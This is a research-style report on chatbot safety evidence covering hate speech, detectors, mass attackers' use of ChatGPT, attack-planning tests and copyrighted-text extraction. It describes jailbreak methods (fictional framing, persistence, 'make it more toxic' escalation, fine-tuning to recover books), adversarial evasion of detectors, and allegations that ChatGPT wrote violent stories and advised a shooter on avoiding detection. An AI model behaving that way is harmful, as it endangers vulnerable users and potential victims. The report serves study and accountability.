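Zhang and colleagues also compared 18 languages and reported that ChatGPT's replies could be twice as toxic in German and Portuguese as in others. For the ten most toxic requests, the average toxicity score was 0.456 in German and 0.420 in Portuguese, about double the 0.212 in Czech, but English averaged 0.421, about the same as Portuguese. In a second set of scores, based on translation, French ranked highest. The ranking isn't reliable, because it's based on only ten requests and the scoring program may work better in some languages than in others.

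The results are also from 2023 and measure toxicity in general, but they suggest that findings from a safety test in one language may not hold in another. Some of the users Molas and Lopes followed tried other languages because they believed that companies mostly monitor English.

Both crude abuse and respectable-looking argument can get past safeguards, for different reasons. A team including Ashique KhudaBukhsh of the Rochester Institute of Technology asked models to make an earlier statement "more toxic", and then to do it again. Good Morning America reported that this easily led some models to produce antisemitism, including Holocaust denial and calls for ethnic cleansing. Each request is only for a stronger version of the previous statement, so the method resembles the gradual escalation that safety training has trouble covering.

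Hate speech written as a polished argument contains no slurs and may look like a history essay or a political speech. No downloadable model refused ADL's conspiracy request, which suggests that models recognise this kind of hate speech less readily. But a model that didn't refuse may still have criticised the theory, so the result doesn't prove that every model wrote propaganda. The evidence on detection is better. SoftHateBench, a 2026 test cited by Becker and colleagues, used hostile arguments that don't technically break a platform's rules. In that test, many systems that could spot open hate speech missed subtler versions.

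### How well detectors catch it

If a model writes hate speech, a moderation classifier may block it before the user sees it, or a social network may remove it later. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on the replies they had labelled. OpenAI's classifier was among the best, with an F1 score of 0.85. It caught about 90% of the hate speech, and about 81% of the text it flagged was hateful.

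It scored 0.91 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.66 on text from the more advanced GPT-4. Perspective, Google's detector, fell from 0.88 to 0.62. Many of the errors were false alarms. Perspective correctly passed only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, over half of which contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts.

Perspective's scores also differed by target group, at 0.93 on text about Christians and 0.67 on text about gay people. Shen and colleagues found that "gay" affected the decisions of each of three detectors more than any other word. Becker and colleagues found a worse problem with the cut-off they had chosen, at which Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including a statement by someone who was glad to be gay. This largely disappeared with the original study's results, so it seems to depend on the cut-off.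 A company that sets its filter strictly could block harmless text by the people it means to protect.

Detectors are also easy to fool deliberately. Shen and colleagues used software to alter 120 hateful texts that three detectors had caught. The detectors then missed 73% to 98% of the altered texts, depending on the method and the detector. Becker and colleagues found that the original sample slightly overstated how easy this was. OpenAI's newer classifier was somewhat harder to fool, but on a fairer sample even the least effective method worked two-thirds of the time.

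Some altered texts no longer attacked the same group or were no longer hateful, so not every success was useful to a propagandist. This weakness matters more for social networks than for chatbots, because users need to have the text before they can alter it.

### Rebutting a hateful claim and writing one

Some of the best-known results come from tests that don't directly measure whether a chatbot will write hate speech. ADL's *Generating Hate* (2025), despite its title, asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama how far they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel. It put 8,600 questions to each model, and Llama did worst.

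ADL's larger AI Index covers six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics between August and October 2025. The chats included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and AI judged the replies. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Gizmodo reported that Grok came last, with 21.

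ADL scored chatbots on whether they recognised a hateful or false theory and explained to the user what was wrong with it, so Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that it wrote hate speech in 79% of its chats. If a user pastes in an antisemitic article and asks for a summary, a chatbot that gives an accurate one without comment scores badly, even though it has added nothing hateful and might refuse to write such an article.

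A chatbot may correct a conspiracy theory when asked whether it is true, yet write a character who asserts it when asked for a script. ADL found examples of this, in which models wrote YouTube scripts blaming Jews for economic collapses, but its announcement doesn't give a rate. A model like gpt-oss-20b, which answers nearly every sensitive prompt with a one-line refusal, writes very little hate speech but also rebuts very little.

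Whether chatbots rebut conspiracy theories still matters, because far more people may ask about one than ask for propaganda. ADL says it designed the Index around average users, not "bad actors", so the Index shows little about what someone could get a chatbot to write by trying hard.

#### Objections to the tests

Meta, which makes Llama, objected to the design of *Generating Hate*. A spokesperson said that people usually ask AI tools open-ended questions rather than making them choose from a list of answers, and that the study tested a model meant for developers. ADL did not test Meta AI, the company's consumer chatbot.

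The first objection has some force, because a model's choice from a list may tell us little about what it would write in its own words. ADL's later Index partly meets this criticism by using a wider range of formats, including open-ended requests. On average, the six models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, so the results don't suggest that fixed questions had made chatbots look worse.

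Meta's second point is harder to dismiss, because a consumer app may have protections that the model alone lacks.

Another complaint about *The Safety Divide* was that its method depended on elaborate prompts. The headline of Gilson's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* included the qualification "if you feed them a really elaborate prompt". ADL's description of its method partly answers the complaint. Its researchers wrote the requests to resemble those of a "savvy but not technically minded user", and elaborate prompts of that sort circulate freely online, though the test doesn't measure how many users would go to the trouble of using them.

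Each chatbot's total also depends partly on when ADL counts criticism of Israel as antisemitism. People disagree about this, so two careful graders could mark the same answer differently. One of the Index's three main categories covers antisemitism directed at Zionists or Zionism, and models did worse on it than on older claims about Jewish control of the media.

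## What is known about chatbots and the writings of mass attackers?

Nobody has shown publicly that a chatbot wrote a mass attacker's manifesto. The nearest known case is a 2025 school stabbing in Finland, in which the attacker may have used ChatGPT for help with a one-page document. After a 2026 school shooting in Canada, survivors and victims' relatives alleged that ChatGPT had written violent stories for the attacker. Several groups have tested whether chatbots will help plan an attack, but the best-known tests don't include a figure for how often chatbots will write a manifesto.

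### Manifestos, fantasies and plans

News reports often lump these cases together as attackers "using ChatGPT", though the attackers may have wanted quite different things from it.

Attackers write manifestos for the public to read. The man who murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 posted one online, and later attackers cited him as an inspiration.

A violent fantasy is usually private. It may be a story in which an invented character kills people, or in which the user does. When a story is alarming, it is often because of something the user said earlier, perhaps in another conversation.

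Someone planning an attack needs information more than prose. A chatbot's answer about a weapon or a building can be calm and factual, with no praise for violence.

A single conversation or document can contain all of these, but how a chatbot handles one kind of request is weak evidence of how it handles another. A model may refuse to write in praise of a massacre, yet answer a practical question because it doesn't recognise the question as attack planning.

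A mass attacker's manifesto usually becomes public, but readers can't tell from the text whether the attacker or a chatbot worded it. The fantasies and practical questions an attacker types to a chatbot stay in the chat log. The log records who wrote what, but outsiders rarely see it unless a court or the police obtain it.

### A manifesto in Pirkkala

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls in a corridor of their school in Pirkkala, a town in southern Finland. Their injuries were superficial, according to the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that he emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack.

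While he was in custody awaiting a court hearing, police told MTV Uutiset that they had a "very strong assumption" that the document was his. A district court later convicted him of three attempted murders. It imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found that he was not criminally responsible, according to Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The Finnish health authority ordered him into involuntary treatment.

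It is much less certain that ChatGPT helped him write the manifesto. The fullest account is *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025), an analysis by a cybercrime lecturer at the University of Portsmouth. The manifesto is a single page of bullet points, about half of it on his preparations and plans. In it he wrote that he had spent six months preparing, reportedly with ChatGPT's help. Solea repeats reports that ChatGPT also helped him write the document, but concludes more cautiously that it is "plausible, though not confirmed" that the chatbot organised his closing checklist and perhaps reworded other parts.

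According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026), the earliest reports said that the manifesto's writer claimed to have used ChatGPT while planning the attack, which isn't the same as having it write the manifesto. Baumgartner also treats the case as one of planning, and noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the case.

The court case revealed that police had found hundreds of searches the boy made with AI before the attack, on subjects including manifestos, mass killings and school shootings, according to Yle. Someone who asks a chatbot about manifestos may want it to write one, but may equally want to read about earlier ones or learn what they usually contain. Yle doesn't say which AI tools he used, and MTV Uutiset's report on the verdict describes the manifesto as his own writing without mentioning ChatGPT.

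The claim has nevertheless become stronger as people have repeated it. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, wrote that the boy had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan. It cited the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which published both Solea's analysis and Baumgartner's, but neither analysis makes so strong a claim.

Reading the manifesto closely doesn't settle whether a chatbot wrote any of it. Solea points out that no technology can accurately identify text written by a chatbot. Attackers' manifestos usually contain long justifications and personal grievances, but this one has few of either. Chatbots often answer in bullet points, but a teenager making a plan might well use them too.

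The boy described himself as an existentialist with a deterministic view of the world. Solea also suggests that a chatbot may have supplied or elaborated those ideas. That would make his motive harder to establish, because the manifesto would be weaker evidence of his beliefs than one he wrote alone. Only a record of his conversations could show which words were his, and none has been published.

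### Violent stories in Tumbler Ridge

Far more evidence exists about what ChatGPT wrote for the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, although most of it comes from people suing OpenAI. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother, then five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Survivors, relatives of the victims and the province have sued the company.

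On 8 December 2026, plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in a federal court in California that quotes some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint is 90 pages long, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). No court has yet decided whether it represents the conversations fairly.

ABC News' *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026) summarises allegations that the attacker began using ChatGPT in December 2024, when she was 17, to explore fantasies of torturing and killing imaginary characters. According to the allegations, she uploaded a photograph in May 2025 and asked for a short story based on it, and ChatGPT wrote one from a victim's point of view in which she carried out a shooting.

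About a month later, OpenAI closed her account because she had discussed gun violence and a bombing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused to write about the attack she proposed, but then described it in detail, including in a story with her as the killer. Employees who reviewed the conversation suggested reporting her to the Canadian police, but the company didn't. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not reporting her.

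Two days after the closure, she signed in with another account she had created more than a year earlier. The plaintiffs allege that she kept getting violent text by presenting her requests as fiction and trying again when ChatGPT refused, and that the chatbot advised her on avoiding detection. By the day of the attack, she had played out the same scenario with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to court documents described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

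If these allegations are accurate, two of the most common ways past a refusal, a fictional pretext and persistence, worked in a consumer app, which normally has every layer of protection. At least one of those layers worked, since OpenAI noticed the conversations, had people read them and closed the account. But closing it removed her access for only two days, and the company, not the model, decided not to call the police.

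A classifier that checked her requests one message at a time would have missed most warning signs. She had allegedly uploaded pictures of her own injuries, talked about real plans for violence and asked to be the killer in the story. A safeguard would have had to connect those facts across months of conversations and two accounts to tell her apart from a novelist.

None of the writing in these reports is a manifesto. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the stories for her to read, and they didn't set out a cause or call on anyone to follow her. The complaint also describes practical questions, including some on the day of the attack, but those were part of planning, not writing. A headline saying ChatGPT "wrote violent stories" therefore fairly summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations, but it would be inaccurate to say it wrote a killer's manifesto.

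#### Why 1,800 refusals don't give a success rate

On 7 December 2026, the day before the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post relaying a report by the news site TechCrunch, the company argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

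ABC News gives the total as some 29,000 messages. Setting the two figures side by side suggests an obvious calculation:

1,800 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 6%

It is not known how often ChatGPT refused her violent requests, because neither side has published how many she made. If she made 2,000, then 1,800 refusals would be 90% of them, but if she made 10,000, they would be 18%. The other 94% of the 29,000 messages can't be counted as requests that ChatGPT granted, because most of the messages may have had nothing to do with violence. The total may also include ChatGPT's replies, in which case she sent only about half of the messages.

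Repeated tries complicate the count further. If a user asks for a story, gets a refusal, asks again and receives the story, ChatGPT has refused half of her requests even though she got what she wanted. A user can therefore receive many refusals and still end up with most of what she asked for.

Some replies don't fit either heading. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given her a string of "safe completions", replies meant to give only as much help as is safe. It said she then complained about the newer updates, and it offered this as evidence against the claim that changes in autumn 2025 had made violent text easier to get. Her complaint suggests she noticed a difference. But a safe completion isn't a refusal, and only the text of the replies would show whether they contained anything they shouldn't have.

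The figure of 500 recommendations to seek help is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's totals, as reported, don't show whether, when it recommended professional help, the chatbot also refused to continue the story or went on writing it.

Both sides have chosen what to show. The plaintiffs have every reason to quote the chatbot's worst replies, and OpenAI has every reason to cite totals that show it resisting. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. But a better count may become possible, because in the days before OpenAI's motion, a federal judge declined to keep the conversations sealed as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny.

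Anyone who counts from the logs will have to decide how to treat repeated tries and how to grade responses, as researchers who run tests do. Even a careful count would cover only one persistent user over more than a year, while OpenAI was changing the chatbot, so it couldn't show how often ChatGPT writes such stories for other users.

### Cases of planning

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), ChatGPT is accused of giving the alleged gunman practical advice beforehand, not of writing anything for him to publish.

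The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism (2026) has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the group links them to more than 70 deaths. The attacks might still have happened and succeeded without the AI. Because the list includes only operational help, it can't show whether attackers want plans more often than manifestos.

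Organised groups have shown more open interest in using AI for propaganda. Baumgartner describes a guide to the subject from a media group that supports Islamic State, and workshops that a group linked to al-Qaeda announced in February 2024. His examples from the far right are mainly memes, images and translated speeches by Hitler and Mussolini. These cases are good evidence that extremists want to use these tools, but they don't show how often chatbots refuse them or how much of the resulting propaganda is text.

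### What the tests asked for

#### Extremist writing before refusals

The earliest well-known test, reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), was mainly about writing. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predated ChatGPT by more than two years, samples of various kinds of extremist writing and conversation to continue. They found that it imitated the samples much better than its predecessor, GPT-2. They thought such text could help draw people into violent far-right movements.

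GPT-3 continued the text it was given and had none of the refusal training that later chatbots received, so the experiment showed what a language model could write but did not test whether users could get past a safeguard. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's own precautions strong. They worried more about copies of the technology that other people might release without any, a concern similar to the present one about open-weight models. Their samples resemble a manifesto more than most of what later researchers asked for, but they are demonstrations and do not provide a success rate.

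#### Five chatbots in 2023

In July and August 2023, terrorism researchers based in Israel tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard (now Gemini), and two smaller services called Nova and Perplexity. For each of five purposes that an extremist might have, they wrote one direct request and one framed as a hypothetical or a story. They sent each request to each chatbot five times without a jailbreak, and five times with each of eight short jailbreaks that were easy to find online. They collected 2,250 replies in total.

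The chatbots gave a relevant answer to 49% of requests without a jailbreak and 50% of those with one. Solea cites the experiment as a sign that people with violent intentions may not need a jailbreak. That is a reasonable reading of the practical requests, but jailbreaks had opposite effects on different types of request. The chatbots answered 10% of requests for help with recruitment without a jailbreak and, judging by the published totals, about 22% with one. For practical skills, the share fell from 74% to about 59% with a jailbreak.

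The MLCommons results were similar, with jailbreaks helping most where models would otherwise have refused. They helped with several kinds of request, including requests to persuade people, which have most in common with a manifesto. The table gives the share of relevant answers for each purpose, combining requests with and without jailbreaks.

| Purpose of the request | Relevant answers |
|---|---|
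| Polarising or emotional content | 87% |
| Practical skills | 61% |
| Disinformation | 52% |
| Attack planning | 30% |
| Recruitment | 21% |

None of the requests was for a manifesto. A manifesto contains emotional content and tries to recruit, but the percentages for those two purposes are at opposite ends of the table, so they don't give even a rough estimate for manifestos. Each percentage also comes from only two requests, repeated many times, and a different pair might have produced a very different figure.

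The definition of success was generous, since any reply relevant to the question counted, however vague. A chatbot might properly answer some of the questions, such as one about first aid for a gunshot wound and another about how terrorists become scapegoats. A reply counted as a success therefore didn't necessarily contain forbidden text.

The chatbots answered 65% of the requests that used a story or hypothetical, compared with 35% of the open ones. The method exaggerates this difference because the researchers first tested their draft indirect requests and discarded those that got no response, but didn't screen the open requests this way. The direction of the result still agrees with other evidence that fictional framing weakens refusals.

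Comparing services that used the same model is more useful. Perplexity, Nova and the paid version of ChatGPT all ran on GPT-4 then, but they gave relevant answers 75%, 54% and 38% of the time. The differences must come largely from what each company had added to the model, such as its system prompt and filters, or from how the services used web searches. These products have all changed since, so the percentages are a poor guide to what they would do now.

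#### Ten chatbots and a fictional teenager

In late 2025, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, and eight of the chatbots would help plan a violent attack. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers.

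The scenarios involved school shootings, political assassinations, bombings and knife attacks. Gizmodo reported that the researchers used accounts in the United States and the European Union, tried each combination twice and collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot if split evenly. Gizmodo called this "not exactly a huge experiment", but it is large enough to identify a chatbot that routinely helps.

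The "eight of ten" figure is a count of chatbots, so it can't be read as an 80% success rate across replies. The eight could include both a chatbot that helped in half its conversations and one that helped in nearly all of them. The figure also weights every chatbot equally, although some have hundreds of times as many users as others.

Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper for ChatGPT, which was among the eight. If that is right, Snapchat may have added protections that OpenAI's own app lacked, much as the services built on GPT-4 differed in 2023. My AI may also have been using a different version of the model.

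According to ASIS International, CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, complained that most of the chatbots had given guidance on weapons, tactics and the choice of targets, all of which is help with planning. The chatbots talked to a would-be killer in the test's scenarios, but the test didn't measure whether they would write out his reasons for killing.

In response to the findings, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. They may be right, since chatbots can change a lot in a few months, but only repeating the test could confirm it. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, replied that its disclaimers tell users that all conversations are fictional. That is a weak defence in a test of attack planning, because accurate information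 about a real target is still accurate when it comes from a fictional character.

#### Newer tests

Two other tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks came out in 2026. Tech Against Terrorism launched a benchmark at the United Nations in July. In its pilot run, almost a third of replies gave meaningful help to someone preparing for terrorism. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models had failed. The first figure is a share of replies and the second is a share of models, so the higher number doesn't mean that models had become worse. A model could fail overall even if only a minority of its replies gave harmful help. In November, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had also got information for hypothetical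 attacks from four leading chatbots.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack, built the Elevate benchmark with Digital Public Square. The benchmark examines how a chatbot responds when someone brings it a grievance. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed the foundation's Mackenzie Rice about its test of 11 chatbots. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* gives the attacks in Tumbler Ridge, Pirkkala and Florida as reasons for building the benchmark.

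Elevate isn't the only group studying this risk, although Jankowicz says almost nobody else is measuring it. *Radicalisation in closed loops*, published in July 2026 by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, assessed general and companion chatbots in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. ISD is concerned that many chatbots flatter their users and imitate a human relationship, so that users come to trust and depend on them in private conversations where nobody else is there to disagree.

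Elevate and ISD test whether a chatbot may encourage a user towards violence, whereas most jailbreak research tests whether a user can get a chatbot to write something harmful. A chatbot could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, it might refuse to write a manifesto but agree at length with the resentments that would have gone into it.

A test of whole conversations is probably more relevant to a case like Tumbler Ridge than one that counts refusals, because the plaintiffs complain about how ChatGPT responded to a troubled teenager over many months as much as about any single story. But such a test wouldn't measure whether chatbots write attackers' texts, because a chatbot can encourage someone without writing anything for them to publish.

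### Why manifestos remain unmeasured

No published test appears to report a separate success rate for attempts to get chatbots to write manifestos. Among the general safety tests, MLCommons has no category for manifestos, and StrongREJECT's requests about violence cover more than writing that justifies it.

Tests of hate speech are the nearest substitute for tests of manifesto writing, because they also ask a model to produce text that is harmful in itself. Judging by those results, a small downloadable model with weak safety training would probably write a manifesto on request, while OpenAI's recent models would probably refuse a plain request and the best-known old jailbreaks. But a manifesto doesn't always contain hate speech. The Pirkkala manifesto singled out girls as victims, but it expressed no general hatred of women, and its stated motive was to do something significant and exciting.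 A model that had learned to recognise abuse of social groups might not recognise a text like that as harmful.

A proper test would need to include requests for several kinds of manifesto, including some with no political cause, and pair each with a harmless request, such as one for a historian's summary or a scene in which a detective finds the killer's notes. The grader would have to distinguish text that justifies killing from text that describes someone who justifies it.

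Publishing the results would also be awkward. Other researchers could check them by reading the manifestos, but a team that released hundreds of convincing manifestos would be distributing propaganda. It could publish its scores and share the texts only with people who agreed to keep them private, though this would make the results harder to check.

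## How often do chatbots reproduce copyrighted text?

Copied text is easier to measure than hate speech or a manifesto, because researchers can compare it with an original. In 2025, a team recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from one commercial model and most of it from two others. But OpenAI's expert found only 24 exact copies when he searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles by the publishers suing the company. Copying at length seems to be very rare in ordinary use, even though a user who tries can get some models to do it. The publishers say the 20 million conversations are a distorted sample, because OpenAI deleted or withheld other relevant ones.

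### How a model comes to hold a text

During training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next word of an excerpt, such as one that begins "drink red wine with", an example from a court brief by OpenAI (2026). The training software compares each guess with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make its guesses more accurate. Over millions of rounds, the model mostly learns general patterns of language. But when the same passage appears many times, the adjustments it produces all favour the same words in the same order, and the model may become able to reproduce the passage.

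Memorisation means that a model has stored some of its training text in a form it can reproduce. When the model outputs that text word for word, or nearly so, it is called regurgitation.

Famous works are the most likely to be stored this way. The opening of a popular novel appears in reviews, study guides, fan sites and pirated copies, while a local news report may appear only once. Developers try to remove duplicates before training, as OpenAI says it does, but a program that deletes identical pages can easily miss a long quotation inside an essay. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that memorisation increases with the number of copies and the size of the model.

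Quotations on websites probably aren't the main source, though. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text for passages they had got models to reproduce. About 61% of the passages were missing, as were 90% of those longer than 150 words. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. They infer that the models learned from complete copies.

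A model that can write out thousands of words of a novel must hold the information somehow, and courts disagree about whether that counts as a copy. OpenAI maintains that a model "does not store any particular excerpt" while it trains. That is true in the sense that the model's files contain only numbers, so nobody could open them and find a chapter.

### Four models and the first Harry Potter novel

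The best test of commercial models is *Extracting books from production language models*, in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more until it refused, stopped or reached a set limit.

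They measured the result with near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that comes out in long, almost exact passages:

near-verbatim recall = words matched in long passages ÷ words in the whole book

A program first finds every run of identical words that the reply and the book share, in the same order. It joins runs separated by only a word or two and discards anything still shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words, not counting repeats or the words in the gaps. HarmBench's copyright check tests whether a reply matches a protected work, whereas this method measures how much of the work the model reproduced. The method is strict, so a model that produced a hundred scattered quotations of 50 words each would score zero.

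The table shows each model's best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue, not the earlier attempts to find a jailbreak.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Tries needed for a jailbreak | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No jailbreak | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
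| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No jailbreak | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok immediately did what the researchers asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until a jailbreak worked, and GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter.

That second refusal explains much of GPT-4.1's low score. When the researchers started again from the openings of later chapters, they found more memorised text, and the model sometimes agreed to a request it had refused earlier. The 4.0% therefore reflects how soon GPT-4.1 stopped more than how little it had memorised, and it is still about 3,200 words. Ahmed and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and reported single runs chosen for how much text they produced.

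The Harry Potter novel was also an unusually easy target. The researchers mostly picked books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude produced more than 94% of each of four books, which were the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States. No model got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan.

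Every model also failed to get past it with a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on the book. The novel was included as a check, because models that were good at guessing how novels continue, rather than remembering them, should have had some success with the new book too.

A small percentage of a long book can also be a lot of text. Grok reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1 produced from the much shorter Harry Potter book.

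Like most published tests, this one ran through the programming interface, where the researchers could adjust settings that app users can't. Recovering the Harry Potter novel from Claude also took 480 requests to continue the text. The researchers told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December.

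Someone who downloads a model can control how each word is selected, which a company's programming interface doesn't fully allow. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers with this control recovered the entire Harry Potter novel almost exactly from Llama 3.1 70B.

### Bringing books back with further training

Further training can make a model reproduce memorised text that it would not normally output. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues published experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, used software to summarise each one, and trained the models to reconstruct the excerpts from the summaries. When given summaries of books left out of this training, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, including unbroken verbatim passages of more than 460 words.

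That 85% to 90% isn't comparable with Claude's 95.8%, because it comes from a much looser measure. Liu and colleagues asked for each excerpt 100 times and counted every word of the book that fell within any matching run of at least five words. They excluded phrases already in the summary, but many five-word runs are ordinary English.

Before the extra training, GPT-4o's replies matched an average of 7.36% of a book's words, and the longest exact passage was 26 words. After extra training only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models matched an average of 48.5% of the words in books by other authors. Only 5.6% of those matched words came from runs of 50 words or more, which is roughly 3% of the text of a typical book. The usual result was many fragments and a few long passages, but there were exceptions. In GPT-4o's replies, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

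Murakami's novels don't contain the other authors' words, so the models must have learned those words earlier. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models on two other sources and asking for text from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami's, but training on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. The researchers' explanation is that training on real novels, which the models had probably seen before, restores their access to other text they had stored.

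They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, from before and after its maker trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version reproduced a good deal of the books. The later version reproduced almost none until they trained it on Murakami, which is strong evidence that the instruction training had hidden the text without removing it.

A person typing into ChatGPT can't do this, but businesses can because OpenAI and Google let customers train models further through their programming interfaces. Liu and colleagues altered GPT-4o and Gemini this way. Turning a plot summary into prose is an obvious task for a fiction-writing tool, so a company that trains a model to do it could unintentionally make it reproduce copyrighted text.

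### Filters that look for copied text

Some developers also check a model's replies, because the model can still have a text memorized after learning not to recite it. Ordinary moderation classifiers can't detect copied text, so a copyright filter has to compare the reply with protected works or some record of them.

Gemini has a safeguard against reciting protected material, separate from Google's adjustable filters. In the first experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes stopped partway through a book and returned an empty reply with a link to an explanation. The researchers found settings that largely avoided this. Liu and colleagues also attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to output filters. These filters evidently stop some copying, but they didn't prevent Gemini from reproducing three-quarters of a novel.

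OpenAI also has a filter, and when it was introduced has become important in court. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing the company, say that OpenAI began studying regurgitation in an effort called Project Giraffe, which led to a filter that can block copied text. They appear to date the filter to after the first lawsuits, though much of the passage is blacked out because of OpenAI's confidentiality claims. If they are right, conversations that took place after the filter was introduced can't show how often ChatGPT copied articles before then.

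### Copying in real ChatGPT conversations

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from this litigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News and its sister papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept brought similar cases. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing those cases in Manhattan, along with claims by book authors.

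OpenAI resisted handing over its users' conversations. It proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then wanted to supply only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

The main figures appear in OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief of 4 September asking Stein to decide the publishers' claims without a trial. The company's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation:

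24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 833,000

OpenAI also lists the rates that the publishers' own experts found. The last column converts each rate into a number that is easier to picture.

| Whose expert | Rate | Cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 120 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 110 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 20 |
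| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 8 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 2 |

The publishers' rates probably differ partly because some of them have far more articles to copy than others. The copies were also short. OpenAI says the longest was 29 words in one analysis and 43 in another. In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI says at most 0.00007% of conversations contained text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words.

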